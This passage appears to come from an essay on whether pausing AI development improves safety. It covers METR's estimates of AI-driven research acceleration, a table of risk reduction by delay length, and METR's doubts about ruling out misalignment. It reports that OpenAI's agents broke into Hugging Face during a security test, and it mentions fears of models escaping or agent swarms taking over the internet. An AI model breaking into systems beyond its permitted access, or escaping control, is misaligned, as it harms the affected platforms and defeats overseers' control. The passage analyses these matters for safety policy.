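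Faster research makes the problem harder. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought this was mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

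If METR is right, an improvement that used to take six months now takes three, and safety researchers have half as long to study each new level of ability. A 90-day wait after each improvement would bring the interval back to six months if other research stopped during the wait. A 14-day wait would bring it to about three and a half.

How much a delay could improve safety depends on the rate of safety progress. The table starts with a 20 per cent transition risk and uses two rates from earlier sections. The slow rate is 10 per cent a year. The fast rate, from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, halves the risk every 2.9 months. Both columns assume that AI becomes no more capable during the delay.

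| Total delay | Risk left with slow progress | Risk left with fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| 6 weeks | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| 90 days | 19.5% | 9.9% |
| 18 months | 17.2% | 0.3% |
| 10 years | 7.4% | Almost none |

If progress is fast, a few months could be among the most valuable in history, and most of a ten-year delay would be unnecessary. If progress is slow, only a delay of many years makes much difference. At the slow rate, the best wait for this risk was about 30 years on the impersonal view, assuming a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year. For people alive today, it was less than a year in Bostrom's basic model.

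On the impersonal view, even a small reduction in risk can justify a short delay. Fourteen days of slow progress would lower the risk by about 0.08 percentage points, which in a million-year future would be worth a wait of roughly 900 years. Häggström's objection is that much longer waits would be better still, which is consistent with the 14 days being worthwhile.

### Does extra time make AI safer?

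Nobody has measured how much an extra month lowers the chance of catastrophe, but there is some evidence of how developers use the time. The Straits Times reports that during Anthropic's six-week delay, the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This work could make it harder for someone to steal a model or for a model to escape. It doesn't show whether the next model will try to escape, and we can't estimate how much the repairs reduced the risk without knowing how serious the faults were.

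Extra time is also more useful when researchers have the right systems to study. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, so using them to study dangerous AI would have been like using bacteria to study human psychology. By 2026, he thinks, models had become an almost endless source of evidence about what can go wrong. Bostrom argues for a late pause on similar grounds. Amodei runs a company that would have lost business in a 2023 pause, but his point about the models holds regardless, at least for technical research. Lawmakers and diplomats could have used the extra years even without better models.

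More evidence has not yet made researchers confident. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from models pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of safeguards or the training meant to give models good aims. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

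If the risk is low because models have limited ability, it will rise as they improve unless safety methods improve too. A pause would preserve the present level of safety while researchers worked on better methods. METR's doubts also show a weakness in any plan to pause until AI is safe, because a company or regulator could not yet reliably tell when it was. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, likewise wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

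Barnett's argument that technologies become safe through use is a reason not to pause, and recent events partly support it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Nobody was hurt, outside investigators studied the incident, and OpenAI paused some development of new models. A ban on AI agents a year earlier would have prevented the break-in, but it would also have kept people from discovering that large groups of agents could behave this way.

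A later failure could be much worse. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If models improve that quickly, developers may have time to learn from only one or two small failures before a much larger one.

The history of other technologies therefore supports continued use of existing models more than rapid training of stronger ones. A pause that stopped companies from training more capable systems, but left current ones in use, would allow the kind of learning Barnett describes. Withdrawing every model would prevent most of that learning, though it might still be necessary if current models were too dangerous to keep using.
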